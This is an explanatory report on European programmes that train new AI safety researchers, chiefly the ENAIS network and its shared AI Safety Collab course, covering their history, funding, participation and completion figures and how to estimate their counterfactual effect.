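# European networks and training programmes for new AI safety researchers

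## What these programmes are and why Europe has its own

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious or catastrophic harm from advanced AI systems. Its technical side covers alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend), security, interpretability (examining a model's internal workings to learn how it reaches an answer) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves). According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the largest group of technical staff works on practical problems with language models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). Policy work includes analysing and drafting rules for AI developers, advising governments and working inside regulators.

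Since 2018, small organisations, most of them run by volunteers or a few staff, have tried to bring people in continental Europe into AI safety research. They run introductory courses, bootcamps, research camps, student groups and fellowships. People in the field call this field-building, meaning bringing people in and supporting them rather than doing the research itself.

In 2017 only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI, and by 2025 more than a thousand did, according to *Building the field of AI safety*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The guide credits much of the growth to field-building, though it grants that the rise of large language models drew in some people without it. Its best evidence is a survey of several hundred people in the field by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. Over 60% of them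 named a specific field-building project among the most important influences on their choice of path. However, the survey covered only people who had already entered the field, and people remember influences more easily than they can say what they would have done without them.

### The usual route into the field

A newcomer typically goes through five stages: first contact, an introductory course, a bootcamp or supervised project, a fellowship, and a job. First contact can come through a podcast, a book, a friend's recommendation or a local group. Local groups are student, city or national groups that run courses, talks and meetings on AI safety.

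The next step is an introductory course, usually a few weeks of reading and discussion alongside a degree or a job. The best-known provider is BlueDot Impact, which started in 2021 and has taught more than 7,000 people. In Europe, many local groups share a course through AI Safety Collab, whose central team handles applications and infrastructure so that local organisers can focus on their own participants. Some groups call these courses "fellowships", which is confusing because the word usually means something much more selective.

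After the course, some people go to a bootcamp, a full-time residential course of one to two weeks. ML4Good, which began in France, runs these. Others join a supervised project, as in AI Safety Camp, where small teams work part-time on a research question.

A fellowship in the stricter sense is a selective, usually paid programme of weeks or months with a mentor or host organisation. MATS, which began as a part-time project of Stanford students, is among the most prominent for research. GovAI runs one for AI governance, and the Talos Fellowship prepares people for policy work in Europe. Competition is stiff at this stage. GovAI reported 1,300 applicants for its winter 2026 fellowship, and *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* cites that figure when discussing frustration over how hard the jobs are to get. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a 2026 essay by a trainee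 field-builder, advises people with no experience to try BlueDot and two other training programmes, ARENA and SPAR, before applying to MATS.

The next step is a job, and few are open to newcomers. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% of them, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The sample is small, and employers never advertise many of their posts. Still, the supply of trained people is large. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimated that the field would train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows for other kinds of work, as 80,000 Hours reports. With so few entry-level jobs for so many fellows, some people go from one fellowship to the next, which the essay on talent pipelines calls "fellowship hopping".

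Careers don't always follow this sequence. One reader of that essay had known vaguely about AI safety for years but became serious about it only after seeing a job advertisement for grantmakers. The employer turned the reader down for lack of background in the field, and the reader then took a BlueDot course, in effect going from the last stage back to the second.

### Why continental Europe wanted its own programmes

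AI safety jobs, funders and mentors cluster in a few hubs, mainly the San Francisco Bay Area and London. *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF* includes an older count from 80,000 Hours' job board, in which 61 of 112 AI safety and policy roles were in San Francisco, 16 were in London and 35 were elsewhere or remote. The job-seeker who started the discussion had found that nearly every suitable position would mean moving to one of these two hubs and was "just not very eager to do that".

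Government jobs follow a similar pattern. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Żurek, 2026) covers advertisements on the same board from March 2023 to March 2026. Of the 386 public-sector posts, 215 were at the UK's AI Security Institute. Most of the others were in the United States and Britain, and only a few were with the EU or its member countries. The board depends on what its editors find and consider important, so it probably misses some posts that national agencies advertise only in French, German or Polish. Even a generous correction for these missing posts would leave London far ahead of any continental city. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute had eight openings, at least seven of them in London.

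The independent organisations that test AI models are in the same places. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* mentions two, METR in Berkeley and Apollo Research in London. Training programmes tend to be near employers and mentors. MATS based its autumn 2026 fellowship primarily in Berkeley and London, and Effective Altruism's *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* listed London as the fallback for anyone who could not get a US visa.

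Until the end of 2020, a graduate from Lisbon or Warsaw could take a job in London without a visa. Brexit ended that, and most EU citizens who want to move to Britain for work now need a visa, often with an employer as sponsor. Small organisations cannot always provide sponsorship. Pivotal Research (2024), formerly the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, held its fourth summer fellowship in London. When it advertised for research managers for a later round there, it told candidates that it could not guarantee sponsorship in all cases. Its move shows how strongly a hub like London can attract even one of the continent's own programmes.

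EU regulation gave AI safety researchers a reason to stay in Europe. The EU AI Act, the Union's law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models under it. This created safety jobs that EU citizens can take without a visa. In August 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised a job in the AI Office's Safety Unit. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, and many AI safety groups grew out of it. *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels*, a call for people to found a group there, describes the city as a hotspot. ENAIS, the European Network for AI Safety, had already cited the Act as an argument for a European network at its launch in 2023, before the Act became law, along with free travel within the Schengen area and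 the isolation of Europe's AI safety communities from one another.

Marius Wenk, an organiser in Zurich, drew these points together in a 2025 proposal on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. Wenk's complaint was that people working on AI safety outside Berkeley and London remained scattered, and that Britain had made it much harder for other Europeans to travel and work there. The remedy was a network on three levels:

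- **Local groups** come first. Volunteers run them in one city, where members speak the same language and can meet without travelling far. They are also a cheap test: if nobody turns up, a national organisation in the same place would probably fare no better. Their weakness is that they seldom have the contacts to help a keen member find work.
- **National organisations** are the level Wenk considers most important. Each would be the point of contact in its country for politicians, companies and university researchers, and would run courses and public outreach in the national language.
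- **An international body** would link the national ones, gather resources in one place, distribute money and start local groups in countries without a national organisation. Wenk's models were the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports effective altruism groups, and the Good Food Institute, which does similar work for alternatives to meat.

Wenk expected the third level to grow out of the second, because starting an international network from nothing would be very hard. Wenk first suggested running the network under the name of an established national organisation, but a reader objected that this would mislead people and lose the network support. Wenk largely agreed, and settled on giving the network a new name while drawing on the national organisation's contacts and resources. Wenk praised the existing network, ENAIS, but wanted something much bigger, and attributed the gap to limited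 funding and to national organisations that were not yet strong enough.

The proposal is based on Wenk's own observation of the field, with no data on whether local groups keep people engaged for longer. It also leaves open the problem that a good local group in a city without AI safety jobs may prepare its best members to leave. Whether that counts as success depends on the programme's purpose.

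### Counterfactual effect and cost per new researcher

A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a programme trains 100 people and 30 of them work in AI safety two years later, but 24 of those 30 would have got there anyway, since many applicants to such courses are already heading for the field. The programme's counterfactual effect is then six careers.

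Cost per new researcher is the programme's cost divided by the number of people who became researchers because of it. If all six went into research and the course cost €60,000, each new researcher cost €10,000. Dividing by all 30 would give €2,000, which understates the cost fivefold.

Nobody can observe the figure of 24. If the true figure were 27, the effect would fall to three people and the cost per researcher would double to €20,000. If it were 21, the effect would be nine people at about €6,700 each. Because an error of three people in a hundred changes the result this much, a published cost per researcher is only as reliable as the method used to estimate that figure. Organisers can ask participants what they would otherwise have done, which is cheap, but participants may flatter the programme. They can also compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place. The best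 method would be to choose among borderline applicants by lot, though a programme with 20 places would need many rounds to produce a meaningful result.

80,000 Hours applies this reasoning to BlueDot, nearly 1,000 of whose 7,000 participants now have full-time AI safety roles. If the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to join the field, that would equal nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and 5% would give nearly 50. The figure of nearly 1,000 also needs care, because the same guide puts the whole field at just over a thousand people in 2025. Either the field has grown very fast since then or the two counts define an AI safety role differently.

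A trained person may take a job that someone else would have done almost as well. 80,000 Hours thinks this matters less than it seems, because few applicants have what employers want and the gap between the best candidate and the next is often large. A reader of the essay on talent pipelines argues that, with 300 to 500 applicants for a post, many similarly capable people lose out and drift into other work. If the reader is right, one more trained applicant adds little, and the money would be better spent on posts. The hiring figures above fit the reader's account better for beginners and 80,000 Hours' account better for senior people, whom most introductory programmes do not produce.

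### Four tests of local capacity

Local capacity is what stays in a place, so someone who takes a course in Prague and then a job in London adds to the field but not to Prague's capacity. Four tests can show whether a programme has built local capacity.

The first test is whether anyone there has a paid post. *Start an AIS safety field-building organization at the city* urges experienced professionals to run city and national groups for at least 20 hours a week, partly because they attract others with similar experience. A volunteer with a full-time job can rarely give that much time. The second is whether newcomers can find a supervisor nearby, since a remote mentor can guide one project but seldom takes on a doctoral student or hires an assistant. The third is whether there are accredited courses, which count towards a degree and which a university has its own reasons to keep offering.

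The fourth is survival after the founders leave, perhaps the hardest for student groups because their organisers graduate every few years. 80,000 Hours warns that university groups can easily fall apart without strong organisers, and the essay on talent pipelines reports that many struggle to stay active and recruit new leaders.

The table gives dates, lengths and locations for four European programmes, with MATS for comparison. The bootcamp locations come from Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, and the 2026 fellowship details come from Pivotal Research.

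| Programme | Start, or round described | Length | Format and size | Host country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENAIS | Launched 2023 | Permanent | Network linking researchers and local groups | Several, across Europe |
| AI Safety Collab | Summer 2025 | 8 weeks | Introductory course with tracks in alignment and governance | Several, in Europe and beyond |
| ML4Good | 2026 | 8 days | Residential bootcamp | France, UK, Hong Kong |
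| Pivotal Research Fellowship | Summer 2026 (fourth round in 2024) | 9 weeks | In-person research with a mentor; about 25 fellows | UK; the organisation began as a Swiss initiative |
| MATS | Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | In-person research with a mentor | Mostly United States, some fellows in the UK |

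## The European Network for AI Safety

ENAIS (pronounced "e-nice"), which links Europe's researchers and local groups, launched with an hour-long event on 5 April 2023. A retreat in Berlin around the same time helped show why European researchers might want such a network.

### The Berlin retreat

The AI Safety Europe Retreat brought 67 people together for three days. Carolin Basilowski and Magdalena Wache organised it with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports small projects on AI and other long-term risks. The retreat was separate from ENAIS, and neither organiser is among the nine people ENAIS thanked at its launch.

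About half the participants were students and half already had jobs. All but one lived in Europe, most of them in Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. *AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective* (Wache, 2023) describes the format as an "unconference", in which participants prepared sessions beforehand and added them to an empty timetable when they arrived. Most sessions had 10 to 20 people, and several ran at once. The organisers kept some slots free for one-to-one conversations, which many participants rated as the most valuable part.

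By the end of the retreat, participants had met an average of 6.7 new people whom they would feel comfortable asking for a small professional favour, such as half an hour's feedback on a draft. Four months later Wache asked what difference it had made, and 36 people replied. Of these, 26 had made useful connections, seven had started research collaborations with people they met there, and four had started field-building projects. Five had applied to MATS because of the retreat, and two of them got into its in-person programme. One person had quit a job to move into AI safety.

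Wache left out projects that respondents said they would have started anyway, to roughly estimate the counterfactual effect. The 31 people who did not reply probably got less out of the event. The share of attendees who made a useful connection was 39% if none of the 31 did, and 72% if they did so at the same rate as the people who replied. Either figure is good for a free event at which most people slept in dormitories. Wache also thought that about 50 more qualified people would have applied if the organisers had not closed applications early.

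A reader asked why established researchers would travel to Germany to meet beginners when they could talk to their peers in London. Wache replied that most new contacts make little difference but a few matter a great deal, so someone who already knows 200 people in the field can still gain from meeting ten more. People also seem to need a reason to ask a stranger for a call, but at an event they can walk over, talk, and leave if the conversation isn't useful. Such meetings often happen unplanned in the Bay Area, but in continental Europe somebody has to arrange them.

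### What the founders promised and what ENAIS built

At first, a "coordination board" of temporary volunteers ran ENAIS. They hoped to raise money for one or more permanent posts, but warned that this could take months and told interested readers not to quit their jobs yet. Their plans included regranting, which means passing on money from a large funder in small grants. They also wanted to help independent researchers find an employer of record, a company that formally employs someone and handles payroll and tax while another organisation funds or directs the work. Without one, a researcher living on a foreign grant may have no employment contract.

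| Plan in April 2023 | Position by October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Directory of people and map of groups | Both in use in early 2025 |
| Events | Monthly online calls; members could also hold events under the ENAIS name |
| Help with employers of record | Not among the activities in ENAIS's advert for a new director |
| Help with funding | Talks with funders about paying for new local groups |
| Possible regranting | Not among the activities in the advert |
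| Permanent directors | Two co-directors in 2024, then one part-time director, who was leaving |
| Contact between researchers and policymakers | A policy lead and a policy course |

ENAIS did best on the items that needed few resources. Members of its directory enter their own location, interests and openness to collaboration, and choose whether the public can see their entry. A directory quickly becomes more useful as it grows, because ten members make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950. A clumsy sign-up form therefore does more damage than it seems to. One of the first people to try ENAIS's form on a phone complained of losing about ten minutes' work because the form did not save answers along the way.

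In late 2024, ENAIS's *There are now monthly coordination calls for European AIS field builders* invited organisers to 25-minute video calls, usually on the last Tuesday of the month. Gergő Gáspár, by then a director, also wrote a newsletter for field-builders. The February 2025 issue (Gáspár, 2025) listed conferences, training programmes and a vacancy for a leader at the Cambridge AI safety hub. It also included a message from the founders of AI Safety Berlin, who had no funding and wanted feedback and co-organisers. ENAIS could not pay them, but it could let organisers in other countries know about the group.

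ENAIS's most ambitious work was helping people start groups. It offered any city or national organiser an advising call and kept its closer support mainly for people who might one day do the work professionally. It referred student organisers to Kairos, which specialises in university groups. By October 2025 it counted AI Safety Dublin and the Dutch Network for AI Safety among the groups it had helped start.

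### The Deep Dive course

By 2025 there were plenty of introductory courses on AI governance, but ENAIS staff noticed that many people who finished one did not know what to study next. Kambar Orazbekov, ENAIS's policy lead, and Rafael A, a Talos fellow, therefore created Deep Dive, a second-level course. They considered using a draft curriculum from Legal Priorities unchanged, but decided it would mainly help lawyers in the United States. They wanted a global scope and more on governance.

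*Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course* (Kambar Orazbekov, Rafael A and ENAIS, 2025) describes a course of eight weekly sessions, each with two to four hours of reading. The course begins with the governance landscape and the difficulty of controlling advanced AI, then covers disinformation and cybersecurity, the effects of AI on political institutions, and AI in warfare. The last three sessions cover lessons from the history of regulation, a comparison of national policies, and international coordination. Participants then spend three weeks or more on their own project, with optional weekly advice calls.

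Groups can add optional sessions on law, economics and the arguments against regulating AI. Making the last topic optional is odd, since anyone who goes into AI policy will hear those arguments often.

*Applications Now Open for Deep Dive* (Kambar Orazbekov, Rafael A and ENAIS, 2025) reported that within about two weeks of the announcement, more than 80 people had expressed interest in taking the course and more than a dozen had applied to lead a group. Twelve leaders could have taught 80 people in groups of seven, so there were enough volunteers at that point. Applications closed in mid-July 2025, and the first regular groups were due to start a week later.

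An expression of interest takes a few minutes, though, while a course like this requires at least 16 hours of reading. ENAIS had already tried the curriculum on a pilot group and called it a success, citing lively discussions and original student papers. It did not report the size of the group, the completion rate or what the participants did next. The figures therefore show that people wanted a second-level course, but not whether it helped anyone into policy work.

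### Coordinating without authority or money

ENAIS cannot tell local groups what to teach, and it has no grants to withdraw if they ignore its advice. Some kinds of coordination do not require this kind of power. For example, if organisers in Prague and Vienna plan retreats for the same weekend in May and hope to attract the same 40 people, both gain if one changes the date. A monthly call is enough for them to find out in time, and nobody has to enforce the agreement because neither group would gain by changing back. Early in 2025, ENAIS published a list of the retreats and conferences planned between March and July.

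Work that takes up one person's time and mostly benefits others is much harder to coordinate. Somebody who runs a city group for 20 hours a week gives up income, and knowing about other groups does not replace that income. One way around this is to reduce the work, as ENAIS does through AI Safety Collab, its shared introductory course.

ENAIS also tried to act as a broker between funders and people who might lead new groups. In 2025 it joined Dutch organisers in looking for someone to found and lead a national organisation. *AIS Netherlands is looking for a Founding Executive Director (EOI form)* asked only for expressions of interest because no funded position existed yet. ENAIS was talking to funders about starting groups around the world and wanted to know how many capable people would be willing to run one. Funders are more likely to pay for a group if they know a leader is available,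 and possible leaders are more likely to come forward if funding seems near, so an organisation in contact with both can help without having money to give.

At the *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum*, ENAIS met student groups from several universities, the Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Each sent one or two people. Attendance was voluntary, and the groups that focused on AI policy sent no one, so the forum could not settle who would talk to Dutch politicians about what.

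A network in this position also cannot stop anyone from starting a bad group. This worried Gergő Gáspár, who considered the risks of a mistake significantly higher in Brussels than in other cities because of its role in AI policy. In the 2024 call to found AI Safety Brussels, Gáspár asked anyone who thought the plan would do net harm to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. ENAIS could withhold its support if the objections were good, but anyone with their own money could still have gone ahead.

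### Why ENAIS stayed small

Marius Wenk, who proposes a larger network in *Scaling AI Safety in Europe* (2025), attributes ENAIS's small size to thin funding and weak national organisations. Wenk thinks the Centre for Effective Altruism works partly because it has money to give out and can start groups where they would do most good. Wenk also points to the Good Food Institute, which gives local groups basic funding of only $1,000 a year each. At that rate, funding 30 European AI safety groups would cost $30,000 a year.

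ENAIS worked on a similar scale. *ENAIS is looking for an Executive Director* (Gergő Gáspár and ENAIS, 2025) offered €25 to €40 an hour for 20 to 25 hours a week, on a six-month contract that the board could renew if performance and funding allowed. The total of €13,000 to €26,000, before payroll costs, is modest for someone expected to set the strategy, start new programmes and raise the money to sustain them.

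Larger sums were available for coordination elsewhere. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, granted $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit that runs coordination groups across about 130 organisations in AI policy and biosecurity. Future Matters had taken over two of these groups from organisations that could not sustain them. The grant is evidence that funders will pay for coordination in Europe, but Future Matters connects established organisations so that they can respond to events together, and a funder can soon see whether that is happening. ENAIS helps newcomers, who may take years to do anything that a funder can measure. ENAIS told prospective directors that AI Safety Collab had reached thousands of participants and that it had helped to start some groups, but neither result shows what would have happened anyway.

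Small projects also had less money available to them than the field's totals suggest. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, put Coefficient Giving's donations in 2025 at $409 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid for the Berlin retreat, gave away $1.2 million.

Wenk's second explanation, weak national organisations, fits less well, because ENAIS relied heavily on a national organisation, AI Safety Hungary. Gáspár had founded it in 2022, Orazbekov worked for both organisations, and Lili Csabai, the operations officer of AI Safety Collab, was also head of operations at AI Safety Hungary. ENAIS therefore had the national support that Wenk recommended, but AI Safety Hungary was not rich. One grant to it, from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was for $22,450, according to the funder's *AI Safety Hungary*.

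Wenk's suggested first step towards a larger network was a monthly check-in call between neighbouring organisations. ENAIS had been offering such calls since late 2024 and was still small a year later. Wenk also expects strong national organisations to coordinate by default, because their leaders meet at conferences. If so, Europe most needs a network in countries that have no organisation, where there is nobody to invite to a call. The network would have to fund something new there, which makes money the more convincing of Wenk's two explanations.

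### The change of director

ENAIS needed a new director because Gáspár was leaving to run EA UK, which supports the effective altruism community in Britain. Gáspár had first organised a university group in Budapest that grew into a national organisation, and was then a part-time director of ENAIS for two years while co-founding a marketing agency for field-building organisations. By the time EA UK announced the appointment, Gáspár had moved to London.

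Teun van der Weij, who was on ENAIS's staff in 2024, had also taken a job at Apollo Research in London by then. Both joined ENAIS's board, so the network kept their advice but lost most of their working hours to organisations in one of the two hubs.

The board wanted the new director to start in November or December 2025. The director would have a lot of freedom, including deciding whether ENAIS should keep helping to start city and national groups. Board members would hold a monthly call with the director and approve major new programmes and significant spending.

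ENAIS does not appear to have announced who got the job. Csabai and Dennis Howell, the head of operations, signed the announcement of the next introductory course in December 2025. They and Orazbekov signed the next big announcement in June 2026. All three were on the team before the vacancy. The board may have hired a director who does not sign such posts or whose six-month contract ran out, or it may have left the position empty.

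A reader of the December announcement, *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Lili Csabai and Dennis Howell, 2025), asked whether discussion group leaders would be paid. ENAIS replied on 1 January 2026 that "funding constraints" made this impossible for that round. An entry for the same course on an effective altruism website, *AI Safety Collab Winter 2026*, credits a grant programme called Lightspeed Grants with providing reliable funding. ENAIS's reply is better evidence, because a note beneath the entry discloses that AI wrote it. ENAIS does not appear to publish a budget.

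Its public activity slowed too. In the six months after the advert for a director, ENAIS posted once from its account on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it had announced most of its projects. That post was the December announcement.

In June 2026 the team proposed the Better Futures Fellowship. "Better futures" is a research programme of the philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues at the Forethought Institute. They argue that making the future good, assuming humanity survives, may matter as much as making survival more likely. In *AIS Collab is Piloting an AGI Preparedness Course*, Lili Csabai, Kambar Orazbekov and Dennis Howell (2026) planned five weeks of reading and discussion on subjects such as the concentration of power, followed by four weeks for each participant to produce a piece of research or field-building.

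The fellowship is the latest evidence of ENAIS's activity. ENAIS scheduled it for 31 August to 1 November 2026, three weeks later than first planned (ENAIS, 2026, *Applications Open*). It was free and remote, with groups of four to eight.

Little about it is specifically European, and it is not for beginners. The organisers mainly wanted people who were already in AI safety, or considering it, and would be willing to switch to better-futures work. By their account, only a handful of researchers do this work, so one more may make a large difference. However, anyone who switches leaves or passes up the work on preventing catastrophe that ENAIS was founded to support.

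## AI Safety Collab: one introductory course shared by many local groups

AI Safety Collab is the introductory course that ENAIS runs with local groups. Participants need no background in AI safety. Each week they read for two to three hours and then discuss the reading in a group of five to ten people. A volunteer peer, rather than a lecturer, facilitates the discussion.

Until 2026 AI Safety Collab had almost the same format as an earlier online seminar, except that separate local groups did the recruiting. EA Cambridge, an effective altruism group, and its collaborators ran that seminar in summer 2021 for 168 participants with 28 facilitators. After an introduction to machine learning, participants met for seven weeks in groups of about five, and could then do a four-week project.

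### Who does what

To join, an organiser fills in a form and attends a call with the other organisers. For its spring 2025 round, AI Safety Collab (2025) asked organisers to copy a ready-made application form, advertise it locally and answer messages on Slack. Amplify, a marketing service, would run online adverts for free if the group paid for the advertising space. Ideally each group supplied enough facilitators for its own members, but it could borrow some from other groups if it had too few.

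ENAIS's central team processes the applications, schedules the discussion groups, trains the facilitators and provides the curriculum. After the course, the local organiser talks one-to-one with each of the most enthusiastic participants and tries to keep them involved.

For the winter 2026 round, ENAIS and colleagues estimated that local organisers would work 2 to 10 hours a week until applications closed and at most 3 hours a week after that. Someone who signed up in late December would therefore spend between 5 and 40 hours in total. An organiser who brings in two participants may spend nearly as long on publicity as one who brings in twenty.

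Gergő Gáspár argued for sharing one introductory course among local groups in *Your group needs all the help it can get (FBB #1)* (2025). Almost every university group runs such a course, and Gáspár thought the logistics took up most of the organisers' time and many groups made the same mistakes. Sharing the course could also help a group survive when its leader moves away. The remaining members may not have ten hours a week to run everything, but one of them might be able to facilitate a discussion group.

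Adam Jones of BlueDot was doubtful, because BlueDot had tried to support a few groups in this way and found that a third party could create more work than it saved, especially on small courses. Groups wanted their own readings, translations or meeting rooms, and whenever a facilitator fell ill there were more people to consult. Jones preferred to offer templates and software that groups could use without help, and pointed out that a group happy with a standard course could send its members to BlueDot instead.

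Gáspár replied that most groups would give up some customisation in return for the help, particularly if they could not run a course otherwise. Chris Leong, who had organised courses for AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, also thought far more people would volunteer to lead discussions than to do scheduling. Leong expected national groups to benefit most and university groups least, because students are already on campus and can easily meet in person.

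The course's later growth supports Gáspár on one point, since many groups did accept a standard course. It is harder to say whether the course saved them time, because AI Safety Collab does not appear to have published a comparison of organisers' hours before and after they joined.

### From Germany to thirty countries

AIS Collab Germany ran the first rounds for which figures exist. Its winter 2023 course had 16 facilitators, about ten online groups and two to four in-person groups. Its summer 2024 course had nine facilitators and nine groups, only one of which met in person.

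In January 2025, *AI Safety Collab 2025* (Evander H., Gáspár and ENAIS, 2025) invited groups elsewhere to take part. For the spring round, 372 people applied, although the organisers did little outreach beyond established local groups. They accepted 312 and placed 236 in discussion groups. AIS Collab Germany describes this as roughly fivefold growth on summer 2024, which is a little generous, since applications rose 4.5-fold and participants about fourfold. A second international round ran from August to October.

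The organisers recorded where 234 of the participants in 2025 lived. London had 32, more than Paris (15) and Berlin (12) combined. The next largest groups were in Moscow (10), Bengaluru (9), New York (8) and Los Angeles (7). Budapest and Amsterdam had five each, Oslo had four, Abuja had three, and Kigali, Bishkek and Almaty had two each.

The geography probably reflects which groups signed up. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses*, a list kept by the French Center for AI Safety, includes Safe AI London, EA Norway, AI Safety Hungary and a Russian-speaking group called Paperclip Minimizers among the groups that have run the course as part of AI Safety Collab. This European network's course had its largest single audience in one of the field's two hubs. The two people in Kigali were too few for a discussion group, so they would have had to join one online with people from other places, much as in any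 other remote course.

### The textbook

In 2025 the governance track used BlueDot's materials, and the technical track used the *AI Safety Atlas*, a free online textbook from CeSIA. According to the Manifund funding appeal *AI safety textbook*, the Atlas began as an adaptation of the Turing Seminar, an accredited course at the French universities ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay. Students there can earn credit for the seminar, while AI Safety Collab offers a certificate.

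Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Atlas*, divide the subject into nine chapters. The first four give an overview: what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, what could go wrong, which strategies might reduce the risks, and how companies, governments and international bodies might govern AI. The other five are more technical. They cover:

- evaluations;
- specification, or why it is hard to tell a system exactly what one wants;
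- generalisation, or why a system may pursue goals that its developers did not intend;
- scalable oversight, or how people can supervise work too difficult for them to check directly;
- interpretability.

A shared textbook saves each group from compiling its own reading list, but every group depends on whoever maintains it. When CeSIA sought funding for the *AI Safety Atlas* on Manifund, the project had more than 600 pages and one full-time worker. CeSIA asked for at least €47,000 to keep it going for six months, and had started using AI tools to keep up with new research. Students rated the newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 on average and the older ones 3.7.

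For winter 2026, AI Safety Collab cut the course from eight weeks, plus an optional four-week project, to an orientation week and four weeks of discussion. The new curriculum was called "Atlas Fundamentals". The announcement of its first Spanish-language group of 2026, which two facilitators in Mexico and Spain led online, listed capabilities, risks, strategies and governance, the subjects of the Atlas's first four chapters. The short course therefore seems to stop before the technical half of the book, so anyone who wants to learn how interpretability works would have to read on alone or go to a bootcamp.

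### How many people finish

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 | Spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 118 | 83 | 372 |
| Accepted | Nearly all | 82 | 312 |
| Took part | 63 attended at least once | 60 attended at least once | 236 placed in groups |
| Completed | 30 | 38 | Left blank in the organisers' report |
| Projects submitted | Fewer than 5 | 2 | Left blank |
| Completed, as a share of applicants | 25% | 46% | Unknown |
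| Completed, as a share of those who attended | 48% | 63% | Unknown |

In winter 2023, 55 of the 118 applicants never came to a session. Leaving them out raises the completion rate from 25% to 48%. There is a reasonable case for doing so, because they never tried the course. But a local organiser estimating how many applicants will finish needs the lower figure.

In January 2025 the organisers advertised a completion rate of 63% "in recent cohorts". That matches the better of the two German rounds, summer 2024, which had 38 finishers out of 60. The two rounds together had 68 finishers out of 123, or 55%. AI Safety Collab was still advertising 63% when it recruited groups for August 2025.

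It is also unclear what participants had to do to complete the course. CeSIA says that courses using the Atlas commonly require attendance at 80% of sessions for a certificate, though providers set their own rules. On an eight-week course, that allows one missed session. In summer 2024, attendance fell to about 38% in weeks six and seven and was 48% in the last week. If those are shares of the 60 active participants, only about 23 people came in each of weeks six and seven, so at least 15 of the 38 finishers must have missed each one, and about nine must have missed the last week. That makes about 39 absences among 38 people before counting any from the first five weeks, so the organisers probably applied a looser rule.

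By December 2025 the advertised rate had fallen to 54%, again for "recent cohorts" and with no denominator. The course may not have got worse, because the two rates may count participants differently. In the 2025 figures an "active" participant was anyone the organisers had placed in a group, whereas in the German rounds it was someone who had attended at least once. If the 54% refers to the 236 people placed in spring 2025, about 127 finished. If 35 of the 236 never attended, those 127 would be 63% of the people who did, the same rate as before. A no-show rate of 15% is plausible, given that 22 of the 82 people accepted in summer 2024 never attended.

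Alongside the 63%, the organisers advertised a satisfaction score of 8.9 out of 10. In the German surveys, participants' willingness to recommend the course scored 7.8 in winter and 7 in summer. The only 8.9 in those surveys is the winter score for "community feeling". The advertised figure may come from another survey, but if it came from this one, it measured community feeling rather than satisfaction with the course.

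AI Safety Collab does not appear to have published separate results for the winter 2026 round, but the page for its Better Futures Fellowship gives running totals of 2,361 applicants, more than 1,000 participants and 173 trained facilitators over 11 iterations of various courses, with an average recommendation score of 8.97. The page gives no completion rate. In 2025, ENAIS told prospective directors that the course had reached thousands of participants, which fits the number of applicants better than the number of participants.

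The shorter format should raise the completion rate whether or not the teaching improves. In winter 2023 attendance fell from about 90% at the start to 40% by week eight, and a course that ends after four weeks of discussion avoids the later part of that decline. Completion rates from 2026 onwards will therefore not be comparable with the earlier rates of 63% and 54%.

### Would they have come anyway?

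AIS Collab Germany says that about 25–50% of participants would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety. The 50% figure comes from winter 2023, when about 18 of the 63 active participants answered the survey, so it represents about nine people. The 25% figure comes from summer 2024, when about eight of 60 answered, so it represents about two people.

Even if those eight had been a random sample, two out of eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 65% (95% interval). But the sample wasn't random, because the organisers surveyed people at the end of the course, when many had already left. It is hard to tell which way this biases the result. People who were already committed to AI safety may have been more likely to finish and reply, which would make the course look less influential than it was, but grateful finishers may have given it too much credit. The organisers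 call the results indicative rather than definitive, yet the summary at the top of their report applies the percentages to "participants" in general.

The two rounds also seem to have measured slightly different things. The winter figure covers engaging with AI safety content or programmes, including BlueDot's, while the summer figure covers taking part in AI safety initiatives. Someone who would have read a few articles without the course, but not joined anything, would count only in the winter figure.

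About a quarter of respondents in each round, four or five people in winter and two in summer, said they planned to explore or pursue a career in AI safety. Having such a plan at the end of an eight-week course does not mean they will get a job in the field.

### What a completion costs, and the proposed reforms

AIS Collab Germany estimates that each completion of the course took 9 to 10 hours of work by organisers and facilitators, which it says is similar to other introductory programmes. That comes to around 300 hours for the winter round and 360 for the summer one. At the €25 to €40 an hour that ENAIS offered its next director, each completion would cost between €225 and €400 if everyone were paid. If only a quarter to a half of those who finished came into the field because of the course, the work per such person would be 18 to 40 hours, though this estimate has the same weaknesses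 as the survey.

As the course grows, the central team can spend fewer hours per participant, and in 2025 the organisers automated some of the administration. Growth reduces facilitators' hours per participant much less, because every additional group needs someone to lead it each week. The course is cheap largely because facilitators are unpaid. Aditya Raj, a former AI Safety Collab facilitator in India, sought donations through Manifund for a separate programme. The more ambitious version of its budget was $61,710, of which $50,000 was for staff.

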